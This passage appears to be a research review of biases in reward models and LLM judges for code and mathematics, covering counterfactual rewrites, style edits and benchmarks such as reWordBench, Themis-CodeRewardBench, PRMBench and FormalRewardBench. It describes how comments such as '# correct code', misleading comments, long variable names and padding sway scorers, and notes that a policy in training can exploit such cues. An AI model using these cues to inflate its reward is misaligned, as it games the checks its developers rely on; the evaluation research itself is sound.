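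*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating how much an attribute, such as length, changes a reward model's score when everything else about the answer stays the same. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers doesn't isolate the effect of length, because long answers in a dataset may also be more careful or more often correct. A better approach is to have a language model rewrite each answer so that only the attribute changes. This would give a perfect counterfactual pair if the model followed the instruction exactly, but it seldom does. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typing errors even when told to change nothing else.

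The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. After the language model has removed the attribute, it puts the attribute back, and the comparison is between the two rewritten versions. The original answer drops out. Both remaining versions have had their typing errors corrected, so the corrections cancel. Write R(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, and Re(y, 1) or Re(y, 0) for a rewrite of y with or without the attribute. The estimated effect for an answer that starts with the attribute is

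`δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))`,

and for an answer that starts without it

`δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))`.

The average of δ over the dataset estimates the effect of the attribute. It is also useful to average δ separately over answers that originally have the attribute and those that lack it, because adding the attribute may have a larger or smaller effect than removing it.

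Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They put typing errors into 30% of the words in reviews that did, so that an opening vowel was correlated with errors. One such review scored −7.6. A rewrite that started with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that started with a vowel again. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the opening vowel had lowered the score by two points. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. As the researchers increased the share of misspelt words, the estimates from raw averages and single rewrites moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

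An estimate from a single rewrite can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 for comments and 0.7 for tidy indentation, and an untidy, commented function scores 1.0. A language model told to remove the comments also tidies the indentation, so the new version scores 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.4. Putting the comments back raises the score to 1.7. The single-rewrite estimate for comments is 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, and the double-rewrite estimate is 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3, which is the true value.

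The cancellation assumes that the side effects of rewriting follow the same pattern in both directions and add to the score independently of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimates are right on average and converge on the true effect as the data grow. Code and mathematics could well violate the first assumption. Adding comments to a function requires analyzing each line, which may lead a language model to fix a bug, while deleting comments doesn't require that analysis. Shortening a proof removes steps, and lengthening it again may introduce incorrect ones. Unlike with film reviews, researchers can guard against this by running the tests on every version and discarding any set in which the result changes.

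On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller length effects than the raw averages did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how people measured it. They compared FsfairX with OffsetBias, a newer reward model designed to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including its preference for length. The double-rewrite estimate showed a smaller improvement than there first appeared to be, and OffsetBias may have started to penalise complexity instead.

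RM-Bench includes the same two models. OffsetBias has higher Hard accuracy than FsfairX in chat (39.3% versus 18.6%) and mathematics (48.3% versus 41.8%), but lower in code (27.1% versus 37.6%). The tests in *RATE* used film reviews, explanations for lay readers and general requests to an assistant, so they give no estimate for code or mathematics. They still give reason to doubt the exact size of any style effect estimated from single rewrites, including the b values above. This doubt does not apply to the low Normal accuracies in code, because those comparisons hold style fixed.

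### Testing both halves at once

A reward model that gave every answer the same score would show no effect of length, comments or anything else, so a measured style effect of zero doesn't prove that a model scores well. Tiwari and colleagues therefore combine edits that preserve the reasoning with edits that break it. The score should stay the same after the first kind of edit, which they call style invariance, and change after the second, which they call logic sensitivity. A model that reacted strongly to every edit would be sensitive to logic but not invariant to style. In an earlier version of the work, they built a test set for this purpose by applying eight types of controlled edit to ProcessBench, a public collection of questions with worked solutions.

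Scores from a Bradley–Terry model have no unit, so the simplest way to judge the size of the two changes is to compare them with each other on the same answer. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the wrong word lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra clause then raised it by 0.19. A model that scores correctness should lower the score for the error by many times more than it changes the score for the clause.

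For process reward models, the result also depends on how the step scores are combined. Tiwari and colleagues use the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained to locate the first error, and the last step score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, which estimates the chance of success at each step. Because each score depends only on the question and the steps so far, extra sentences at the end of a solution can lower the total under the lowest-score rule but never raise it. Under the last-score rule, a single closing sentence can raise or lower the total substantially. The same padding may therefore seem harmless in one model and have a large effect in the other because of the scoring rule, regardless of how well either model follows the argument.

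Some tests in *reWordBench* require only that the ranking of two answers stay the same, even if their scores change. For these tests, Wu and colleagues use edits that may alter the answers but should not alter which one is better. This suits code, where a developer may reasonably want comments to raise the score. Adding comments to both programs in a pair can raise both scores, as long as the working program still scores higher. On the criteria view, it is fair to require strict invariance only of a score meant to measure correctness alone.

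The documented function that was supposed to add the integers from 1 to n could be used to test both style edits and correctness edits. Deleting its docstring and comment changes no output, so a correctness score should not change. Changing `range(1, n)` to `range(1, n + 1)` adds four characters, including spaces, and makes every output correct, so the score should rise sharply. Running the function before and after each edit confirms which one changed its behaviour.

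## What learned scores respond to in code

Code is better than prose for testing style effects because a researcher can delete a comment, rename a variable or add an unused function by a fixed rule, then check that the program still behaves the same.

### Edits that leave behaviour unchanged

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran this test on six LLM judges, none of which was a trained reward model. The programs came from a series of online programming contests for beginners. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), the researchers took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect human submission, and removed all comments from the code. A judge read the task and one program, reasoned in writing, and then answered "correct" or "incorrect".

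Each of the six edits changed one thing. Three added a single comment at the top that described the code as correct, as written by an expert, or as written by a beginner. The fourth added two or three comments that wrongly described what the code does. The fifth replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, and the sixth inserted a working function that the program never calls.

The program below is one of the wrong submissions after the first of these edits, condensed and with its variables renamed. The task is to find how many power strips with A sockets each are needed to turn one socket into at least B.

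```python
# correct code
sockets, needed = map(int, input().split())
missing = needed - sockets
strips = 0
if missing >= 0:
    strips = 1
    while missing > 0:
        missing -= sockets - 1
        strips += 1
print(strips)
```

When each strip has four sockets and three are needed, the program prints 0 instead of 1. The judge rejected the original submission, which didn't have the comment, for this reason. After the comment was added, the judge still wrote in its reasoning that the output should logically be 1, but its verdict was "correct".

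The table gives the percentage of Python programs that four of the judges accepted, first for right programs and then for wrong ones.

| Edit | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 / 36.9 | 79.7 / 36.5 | 64.2 / 19.3 | 49.0 / 16.5 |
| "Correct code" | 92.2 / 49.0 | 88.1 / 48.2 | 82.8 / 34.7 | 83.3 / 41.9 |
| Expert author | 84.6 / 39.2 | 81.3 / 39.8 | 63.2 / 18.7 | 46.2 / 16.5 |
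| Random long names | 87.3 / 44.6 | 84.3 / 48.2 | 73.0 / 31.0 | 50.0 / 18.1 |
| Unused function | 77.7 / 32.8 | 81.6 / 43.2 | 60.7 / 19.8 | 44.4 / 17.2 |
| Beginner author | 79.6 / 29.0 | 76.0 / 32.2 | 53.2 / 13.2 | 49.5 / 15.1 |
| Misleading comments | 60.5 / 17.5 | 68.8 / 23.5 | 48.7 / 14.5 | 24.5 / 7.0 |

Results were similar in the other languages. Averaged over all judges and edits, accuracy changed by 7.4 points in C++ and 8.0 in Python, with the rest in between. The effect varied far more between edits. Misleading comments changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average, nearly always towards rejection. The words "correct code" had an effect of similar size towards acceptance, from about 9 points for GPT-4o to about 29 for Llama 3.1 8B. Attributing the code to a beginner lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and random names changed it by 4.3 points, usually towards acceptance. A single unused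 function changed accuracy by 3.1 points in no consistent direction, and the claim of expert authorship changed it by less than 2 points.

Most of the comments changed how readily a judge accepted any program more than they changed its ability to tell right programs from wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted right programs 47.8 percentage points more often than wrong ones before any edit, and 43.2 points more often when both carried the comment "correct code". For Llama 3.1 70B, which had been rejecting half of the right programs, the comment widened the gap from 32.5 points to 41.4. This shift in acceptance would do little harm if every program carried the same comment, but it is dangerous when only some do. Llama 3.1 70B accepted 41.9% of wrong programs with comments praising the code, but only 24.5% of right programs with misleading comments.

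Renaming seems to work differently. It raised GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong programs by 7.7 points and of right ones by only 2.6. For Gemini, the increases were 11.7 and 4.6 points, so both judges became worse at telling right programs from wrong ones. In its written reasoning about the power-strip program with random names, the judge described printing 0 as the right behaviour, an error it had not made under the "correct code" comment. The random names may have made the program harder to follow.

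In follow-up tests on Gemini and Python, Moon and colleagues varied the length of the random names. One-letter names made the judge stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and this effect grew with length up to 48 letters. A preference for readable code can't explain this, because 48 random letters don't make a name more readable. Unused functions also had a clear effect once there were enough of them. Adding eight lengthened the average correct program from 327 characters to 1,938 and raised the share of wrong programs the judge accepted from 36.5% to 53%.

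Moon and colleagues also tried to reduce these effects by having Gemini write test cases first and then reason through the code on each one. The average effect of an edit fell from 8.4 points to 4.1 on incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. Most of the effect of misleading comments disappeared, but "correct code" still raised acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points, compared with 8.4 before. Overall accuracy on unedited programs dropped from 71.6% to about 67%. Gemini predicted the test results rather than running the tests in an interpreter, where comments would have had no effect.

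The researchers also conclude that larger models are no more robust than smaller ones, since misleading comments moved GPT-4o by 20.8 points and GPT-4o-mini by 16.1. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the smaller judges rejected most correct programs to begin with (Llama 3.1 8B accepted only 12% of those in Python), so their acceptance rates had less room to fall. All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them.

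Some of the judges' behaviour is reasonable inference. Ordinary code probably does have more bugs when a comment says that a beginner wrote it and that it might not work. But a comment stops being evidence once the program's author can gain from it, as a policy in training can.

### The same kind of edit on reward models

Results on LLM judges may not carry over to reward models, because reward models do not write out their reasoning. In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues tested comparable edits on seven reward models that return a plain score, including InternLM2-20B-Reward and a later version of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and on three that compare two answers in a prompt. The Python pairs came from RewardBench.

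One task is to write a function that keeps only the integers in a list. The right program returns the filtered list, and the wrong one computes it but returns the original. Wu and colleagues shortened all the names and removed extra whitespace in both programs. In a second test, they put "# bad" after every line of the right program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one, and in a milder version they put "# bad" on both. They also pasted the wrong program below the right one, and vice versa. The added code never runs because every program ends in a return statement, but the two answers now contain nearly the same text in a different order.

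Accuracy fell for all the models, and under the more adversarial edits it often fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the benchmark's 28 kinds of edit, which also cover chat, mathematics and safety. A reward model that Wu and colleagues trained in the standard way dropped from 86.6% to 65.9% accuracy on code and mathematics together. That drop includes the effect of edits to the prompt, such as encoding it in a simple cipher, so it overstates the effect of code style alone.

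These edits don't all reveal the same fault. If labels such as "# good" reverse a ranking, the model is giving weight to a claim about the code. A drop after shortening the names is harder to interpret, because names carry real information. A variable name like `total_sum` shows what the programmer intended, and a scorer that uses the name to find a bug will do worse without it, as a person would.

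For *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) built a larger set of edited programs, based partly on the biases that Moon and colleagues had tested. Each item contains two to five solutions to one contest problem, all written by the same language model, and only one solution passes every test. The researchers made three flattering edits to wrong solutions and three damaging ones to right solutions, so that surface cues are always misleading.

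They used it on verifiers, language models they had trained to reason about the group and then name the best program. Larger verifiers did better, as did those allowed more reasoning tokens in training. A verifier with 14 billion parameters, trained with a limit of 16,384 reasoning tokens, picked the right program 88.0% of the time on unedited groups and 83.7% on edited ones. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a verifier of the same size scored 73.2% on unedited groups and 58.1% on edited ones. The smallest verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters and the same 4,096-token limit, scored 42.7% on unedited groups and 31.2% on edited ones, slightly below the 32.1% expected from guessing.

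Paul and colleagues then ran ordinary reward models on pairs from this edited set. On the Python pairs, where guessing gives 50%, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 57.7% and Athene-RM-8B, another general reward model, scored 47.0%. CodeScaler-8B, which is that Skywork model trained further on programs checked by tests, scored 75.4%. The 32-billion-parameter model in the Themis series scored highest, at 83.0%.

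There are no figures for the same pairs before editing, so these results alone don't separate the effect of the edits from the difficulty of the programs. Paul and colleagues also had the models rank 40 unedited solutions to each problem in the collection that the edited pairs come from. In Python, the rankings correlated with the test results at 0.39 for the Skywork model and 0.44 for CodeScaler-8B. The two models are therefore fairly close on unedited contest programs but 18 points apart on edited ones, which suggests that the edits account for much of the Skywork model's poor result.

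### Real code changes and partly correct programs

Most of this evidence comes from contest problems, which are short and self-contained. Paul and colleagues' benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, covers more of what programmers do. It has about 8,900 pairs in eight languages (C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby), and each pair tests one of the five criteria that the Themis reward models score.

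Some pairs come from existing collections of buggy and repaired programs, or of slow and fast ones. The rest come from single-purpose GitHub commits, as do many of the Themis training pairs. The researchers kept a commit only if a reputable project had accepted it and never reverted it, and if several language models agreed on its purpose. A language model then wrote a request that either version of the code could answer.

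The table shows accuracy on three of the criteria, with the results on the edited Python pairs in the last column.

| Reward model | Functional correctness | Execution speed | Readability | Edited Python pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 82.5 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 82.1 | 63.2 | 73.2 | 47.0 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 87.3 | 64.6 | 75.1 | 57.7 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 87.4 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
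| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 88.8 | 61.3 | 65.8 | 55.9 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 91.8 | 83.7 | 86.1 | 74.5 |

A model's functional correctness score, in the first column, is a poor predictor of its score on the edited pairs, in the last. The Nemotron model has the highest functional correctness score of any existing model in the comparison, yet it does little better than guessing on the edited pairs. The Skywork model and CodeScaler-8B score about the same on functional correctness, but their scores differ widely when surface cues favor the wrong answer.

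The functional correctness scores are also averages over easier and harder sources. Paul and colleagues found that most reward models did much worse on bug fixes from GitHub commits than on contest programs. Most also struggled to tell a fully correct program from one that passes most of its tests. The first finding is based on more than 800 commit pairs. The evidence for the second is thin, with only 37 pairs, all in Python, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about eight points.

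Weak understanding of code explains both results at least as well as style bias does. The two versions of a file in a commit usually share most of their text, names and layout, so there are few differences in style that could affect their scores. A program that passes most of its tests will also look much like one that passes them all. Earlier results also suggest weak understanding. On RM-Bench, where both answers to a coding problem can have the same style, the best model of 2024 picked the working program only 57% of the time.

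Other causes are possible. The correctness of a change to one file can depend on files that the scorer never receives. The labels are also less certain than those for contest programs, because they come from developers' acceptance and agreement among several language models, not from tests.

A better control would be to format both versions the same way, delete all comments and score them again. If accuracy rose, differences in presentation had been misleading the model; if it stayed the same, the model either didn't understand the change or lacked the necessary context. Renaming variables should be a separate step, because it could lower accuracy simply by removing useful information. The researcher could then add careful documentation to the buggy version alone. A model with a strong preference for style would change its ranking, while one that didn't understand the code would have been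 guessing all along. Most reward models probably have some of both faults, and the two steps together would show how much of each.

### Where judges and developers part

A test suite can't measure what developers want from an answer beyond working code. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, therefore compared automated choices with those of developers at work. They used more than 500 pairs from each of three settings. Developers chose between two completions inside their code editor in the first setting, two edits to code they had highlighted in the second, and two chat replies to a programming question in the third.

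To find out what drove the choices, the researchers had a language model read batches of pairs and list concrete differences between the answers, such as more error handling or a longer explanation. Human annotators drew up criteria too, and a language model merged the two lists. It then marked, for every pair and criterion, which answer had more of the quality or whether they were equal. These marks became the inputs to a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a choice between two options. The researchers fitted one regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's. For criterion i, the difference

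`β_judge,i − β_human,i`

is positive if the judge gives the criterion more weight than developers do.

Two of the 13 judges were reward models. Even the best predicted developers' choices only moderately well, with 68.1% for completions, 56.1% for edits and 67.4% for chat. These figures exclude the many pairs on which the judge reversed its choice when the two answers swapped places. GPT-5 scored 62.7% on completions by this measure, but 54.2% when reversals counted as errors. On 30 pairs per setting, the majority of human annotators matched the original developer 83.3% of the time for completions, 66.7% for edits and 70.0% for chat. The ceiling for edits may therefore be quite low, though with only 30 pairs the standard error is about nine points.

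The two reward models did worse. PairRM was at chance in all three settings, and GRM-Gemma-2B did better than chance only on completions, with 60.8%. Order can't have affected their results, but both are small general models, with 0.4 and 2 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about larger reward models trained on code.

Mittal and colleagues found eight criteria on which the judges as a group differed significantly from developers. In chat, judges showed the familiar preference for length, favouring longer explanations of code while developers favoured shorter ones. For completions, however, the judges gave too much weight to whether the code was functional and logical, and too little to whether it was explicit and clear. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In one example, the developer chose the edit with more comments and less error handling, and the judge chose the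 other.

So the judges had no general preference for style over substance, and in two of the three settings they gave clarity less weight than developers did. But the labels record which answer a developer chose, not which one worked, so these results don't show that the judges assessed correctness well. A developer may have chosen the clearer of two completions even though it contained a bug. The group results also mainly describe LLM judges, because 11 of the 13 judges were language models that gave verdicts.

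### When readable code deserves credit

When two programs both work, a reward model should usually prefer the more readable one. Themis-CodeRewardBench rewards this preference with about 1,500 pairs in which the better answer is the more readable or maintainable version, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranks 75% of them correctly. RM-Bench penalizes a preference for richer presentation when it leads the model to choose a wrong answer. The same preference can therefore raise a model's score on Themis-CodeRewardBench and lower it on RM-Bench.

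Readability is a legitimate goal when the user wants maintainable code and the programs being compared are all correct, but it becomes a shortcut when it changes the scorer's judgment of correctness. Even when readability is a goal, the scorer has to understand the code to tell whether the comments help. The docstring of the documented summing function will mislead a maintainer who trusts it, so the function deserves less credit for readability than its layout suggests.

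Readability and correctness also tend to go together in real projects. Paul and colleagues trained one version of their 8-billion-parameter model with readability as the only criterion in its code pairs, and it still ranked 76.6% of the functional correctness pairs correctly. They note that improvements to other qualities often come with functional changes. Some of the accuracy must also come from the model's earlier training on general preferences. Still, readability can be useful evidence of correctness in code that people wrote for their own purposes, which is why a model might learn to rely on it.

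A single score does not show whether a program earned it by being correct or by being readable. Suppose that the score adds up correctness and readability, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights a and b as in the RM-Bench estimates. If a and b are both 1, the terse working function and a perfectly readable broken one each score 1. If a policy's average reward rises by 0.2, its programs may work more often or may only have better names. Correct programs are certain to outscore incorrect ones only when a is larger than b. By those estimates, a is not larger than b for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B in code.

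Separate scores would solve this if each one measured the quality it is named for. But Liu and colleagues found that, in code and mathematics, the correctness score of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A developer who trained only on that score, without the model's verbosity score, would still have had a poor signal.

Separating the scores may have helped in a more limited way. Over all domains of RM-Bench, the Nemotron model scored 81.0% on Easy comparisons and 56.1% on Hard ones. These results convert to weights of 0.36 for style and 0.52 for correctness, compared with 0.66 and 0.57 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Style affected the Nemotron model's scores less, but the model was no better at finding errors. The two models differ in size, data and much else, so the separate scores may not be the reason.

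Themis-RM-8B is a better example for the criteria view, with 91.8% accuracy on functional correctness and 86.1% on readability. Naming the criterion explains only a small part of that, since the model still reached 90.6% and 82.1% when Paul and colleagues trained it without any criteria in its instructions. High accuracy on each criterion also doesn't prove that the model can distinguish the criteria, because most of the commits behind these pairs had a single purpose and the other qualities rarely favoured the other answer. A pair like the two summing functions is a harder test, because correctness and presentation favour different answers.

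## What learned scores respond to in mathematics

A worked solution in mathematics cannot be run like code, so researchers who edit one cannot easily check that the reasoning still holds. Comparing final answers helps only when the edit changes the answer. Researchers have mostly made cruder edits, such as deleting the question or inserting an assumption, or have used formal proofs, which a program can check line by line. Most of the scorers they tested are process reward models or LLM judges, whereas RM-Bench focused on models that score whole answers.

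### Deleting or changing the question

In one problem from the test set of Tiwari and colleagues, Jeff works 3 miles from home and walks there and back 5 times a week. A correct solution adds 3 and 3 to get 6 miles a day, then multiplies by 5 to get 30. Xu and colleagues made six edits to items like this one. Three changed the question by deleting it, replacing it with an unrelated one, or altering its numbers, so that Jeff might work 8 miles from home. The other three deleted the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

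They applied these edits to 32 solutions per question, scored them with a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model, and measured how much each score changed in either direction. They show the results as plots rather than averages. Deleting the question changed the scores least, and of the deletions, removing everything but the final answer changed them most. Altering the numbers had a larger effect than swapping in an unrelated question, especially on GSM8K's grade-school problems.

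Xu and colleagues report figures for best-of-N selection. The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct, averaged over GSM8K and three harder collections (MATH500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math). A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model generated the answers for the Skywork scorer, and a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated them for the other two scorers.

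| Scorer | One answer, no scorer | Full input | No question | First half deleted | Second half deleted | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 16 answers | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Llama process model, 8 answers | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama outcome model, 8 answers | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |

Without the question, the two Llama scorers kept between 71% and 77% of their gain over a single answer. The outcome model lost 3 points without the question, the same as without the first half of the solution, so the question was a meaningful part of its input. The differences in the Skywork row are too small to interpret. On MATH500, with eight answers to choose from, deleting the second half of every solution raised Skywork's accuracy from 84.6% to 87.0%, which is probably chance.

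Given an unrelated question, the Llama scorers did slightly worse than taking a single answer. A perfect scorer would also lose its whole advantage, because none of the candidates answers the new question and so none should score higher than the rest. Altering the numbers should also lower the score of Jeff's solution, which is wrong if he lives 8 miles away. These large shifts are evidence that the scorers use the question when they have it.

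Xu and colleagues' results support a narrower version of their conclusion that scorers check for consistency, because a scorer could catch both edits by comparing the figures in the question with those in the solution, without following the argument. A better test would be a wrong solution that uses only the right figures, such as one that multiplies 3 by 5 and answers 15 but leaves out the walk home. Xu and colleagues did not test errors of this kind or vary the wording or layout.

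### Rewording steps and inserting assumptions

Tiwari and colleagues varied both the wording and the logic. They used GPT-4o to make eight kinds of edit and then check that each edit had its intended effect. The researchers themselves inspected the cases where a score changed by more than 0.5. The table gives the mean change for two process reward models, whose scores run from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Example | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
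|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | "Compute the sum" becomes "add together" | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | Announce a division before doing it | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove words | State a formula without the lead-in | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder a step | Give the result first, then the reason | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap the question | Put Jeff's solution under a question about ropes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Alter the question's numbers | 8 miles instead of 3 | −0.85 | −0.45 |
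| Insert an assumption | Suppose that two unknowns both exceed 20 | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | Leave only the solution | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The row for swapped questions is unreliable. The Qwen model reacts more strongly in these averages, but the paper's text reports typical drops of about 0.8 for Skywork and almost none for Qwen. The paper also contradicts itself on inserted assumptions. The Qwen model misses them according to one caption, but its average drop is 0.78. The paper's claim that the two models have opposite blind spots therefore has little support.

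The results for the four style edits are more reliable. No mean change exceeds 0.04, and no standard deviation exceeds 0.08, so the small means are not the result of large changes in opposite directions cancelling out. This is evidence against the idea that every learned scorer for mathematics prefers longer or smoother writing. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an outcome model, showed a strong style effect in mathematics on RM-Bench, but these two process models show very little.

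The edits were mild, though: they changed the wording inside a step and never added headings, a confident claim that the answer had been checked, or a page of extra reasoning. They were also made to ordinary solutions. In the same paper's reinforcement learning runs, rewording did lower a smaller Skywork model's scores for solutions from a policy trained to raise that model's scores.

The results suggest that the models detect errors unevenly. Both models' scores fell clearly when the question's numbers changed, which agrees with Xu and colleagues, but the Skywork model's average drop was only about half the other model's. Part of that gap may come from the starting scores, because ProcessBench includes wrong solutions and a score already near zero cannot fall much further.

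The small drop in Skywork's score for inserted assumptions may be partly justified. In Tiwari and colleagues' example, the added sentence follows a sound first step, and if no later step uses the assumption, the final answer will still be right. Skywork's model estimates the chance of a correct result, so its score should fall less for a harmless error than the score from Qwen's model, which identifies the first wrong step.

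### Wrong steps that score as right

Directly counting missed errors requires a label on every step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports such counts for PRMBench, a benchmark for step scorers. The last column below shows the false-positive rate, the percentage of wrong steps that a scorer accepts as right.

| Scorer | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
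|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 69.3 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 82.9 | 41.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 26.1 |

The first two models return a number for each step, and they let most errors through. GenPRM-7B, which writes out its reasoning, instead rejects nearly half of the correct steps. Accepting too many errors is common among process reward models but not universal, and results on logic and science problems vary in the same way. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 86.0% on correct solutions and 16.5% on flawed ones in the mixed category, while the larger ReasonEval-34B scored 4.5% and 40.5%.

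Agrawal and colleagues trace it to the training labels. In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of step labels, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of full solutions are. A ten-step solution with a single mistake counts as one wrong solution but contributes nine correct steps.

This could favour plausible errors. A scorer that learned exactly the right probabilities from these labels would give a step a score of 0.73 when it had no evidence either way. The evidence against the step would have to exceed 2.7 to 1 to bring the score below one half. A plausible wrong step gives little evidence of its error, so it would pass even if the scorer ignored length and layout.

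But the imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen model on matched pairs, which contain as many wrong steps as right ones, and kept the usual loss, which is computed separately for each step. The false-positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.0%. Balanced labels alone therefore did little to reduce false positives, though effects of the model's earlier training may have persisted.

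Their remedy, PRISM, also changes the loss. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss to compare a right and a wrong next step that follow the same question and earlier steps. PRM800K supplies about 26,000 such pairs. Agrawal and colleagues raise the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. In Jeff's problem, "6 × 5 = 30" would be a wrong first step because nothing has yet established the 6. Training moves from easy pairs to hard ones and leaves out those in which the model currently scores the wrong step higher. The later-step pairs teach a scorer what belongs at each point of an argument. They may do less to help it spot false statements, since the later step can be true.

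PRISM lowered the Qwen model's false-positive rate to 47.1%, while the percentage of right steps that it rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. A stricter cut-off on the old scores could produce a similar trade. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong steps follow normal curves with equal spread, as in the RM-Bench calculation. The distance between the curves is then

`Φ⁻¹(right steps accepted) − Φ⁻¹(wrong steps accepted)`.

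It barely changes, from 1.18 before PRISM to 1.21 after. But Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off for PRISM over a range of cut-offs, so the assumption of equal spread may hide a real gain. On ProcessBench, the measure that combines accuracy on correct and flawed solutions rose by 0.6 points on GSM8K but fell on the other three sets, including by 1.9 points on OlympiadBench.

Agrawal and colleagues defend the trade with an argument about best-of-N. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, α the false-positive rate and β the share of correct solutions that the scorer rejects. If the scorer only accepts or rejects, then as N grows the chance that the selected solution is correct approaches

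`p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]`.

This limit is 1 when α = 0, whatever β is, provided the scorer accepts some correct solutions. When α is above 0, the limit stays below 1 however many solutions the developer samples, and rejecting more correct solutions (a larger β) lowers it further. If 30% of solutions are correct and the step-level rates above held for whole solutions, PRISM would raise the limit from 37% to 44%.

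A real scorer gives graded scores, so moving the cut-off would not change which solution is selected. The selection results are therefore the best evidence that PRISM did more than make the scorer stricter. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of up to 33% in best-of-N and up to 22% when the scorer guides the search step by step. A small policy trained with the PRISM scorer reached 42.5% on GSM8K, compared with 31.2% for one trained with the original scorer, but it did slightly worse on two harder sets.

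### Formal proofs with planted errors

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to get labels that don't depend on anyone's judgment. The checker can reject a bad proof without a learned score, but it gives no credit to a proof that fails only at its last step. The researchers want scorers that could give such credit, although their benchmark tests only whether a scorer ranks a valid proof above an invalid one.

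The benchmark has 250 pairs based on competition problems. The valid proofs come from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the invalid answers in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

- It changed one small detail of a valid proof, such as the name of an assumption.
- It added comments defending a proof that another model had got wrong.
- It wrote Python code instead of a Lean proof.
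- It wrote a proof with a typical mistake, such as applying the wrong rule.
- It wrote a long, elaborate proof that fails.

This proof, adapted from one of their examples with the comments reworded, belongs to the second group.

```lean
theorem times_zero (n : Nat) : n * 0 = 0 := by
  -- Swap the factors so that zero comes first
  rw [Nat.mul_comm]
  -- A product that starts with zero is zero
  rw [Nat.mul_zero]
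```

The comments describe a sound argument, but Lean rejects the last line. `Nat.mul_zero` is the rule for a product that ends with zero, and the swap puts the zero first. Without the swap, that line would have proved the theorem.

Ulusan and colleagues tested 26 language models, some of them trained as judges, both by having them score proofs separately and by having them compare proofs directly. In the first test, called pointwise, a model succeeds only if it gives the valid proof a higher score than the invalid one, so a tie counts as a failure. Skywork-Critic-8B scored 0% on the pointwise test but 22% on direct comparison. It may have given both proofs the same score every time, so a pointwise result below 50% does not show that a model prefers invalid proofs.

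In the pairwise test, a model sees both proofs together, once in each order, and must choose the valid one both times. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and a model that always chooses the first proof gets 0%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both tests, with 70.1% pointwise and 59.8% pairwise. All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models are much stronger.

The table breaks down the pairwise results by the kind of invalid answer.

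| Model | One small change | Defensive comments | Python | Typical mistake | Long proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 72 | 50 | 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 40 | 38 | 46 | 36 |
| Selene-1-70B | 44 | 44 | 96 | 18 | 20 |
| CompassJudger-14B | 28 | 34 | 100 | 12 | 2 |
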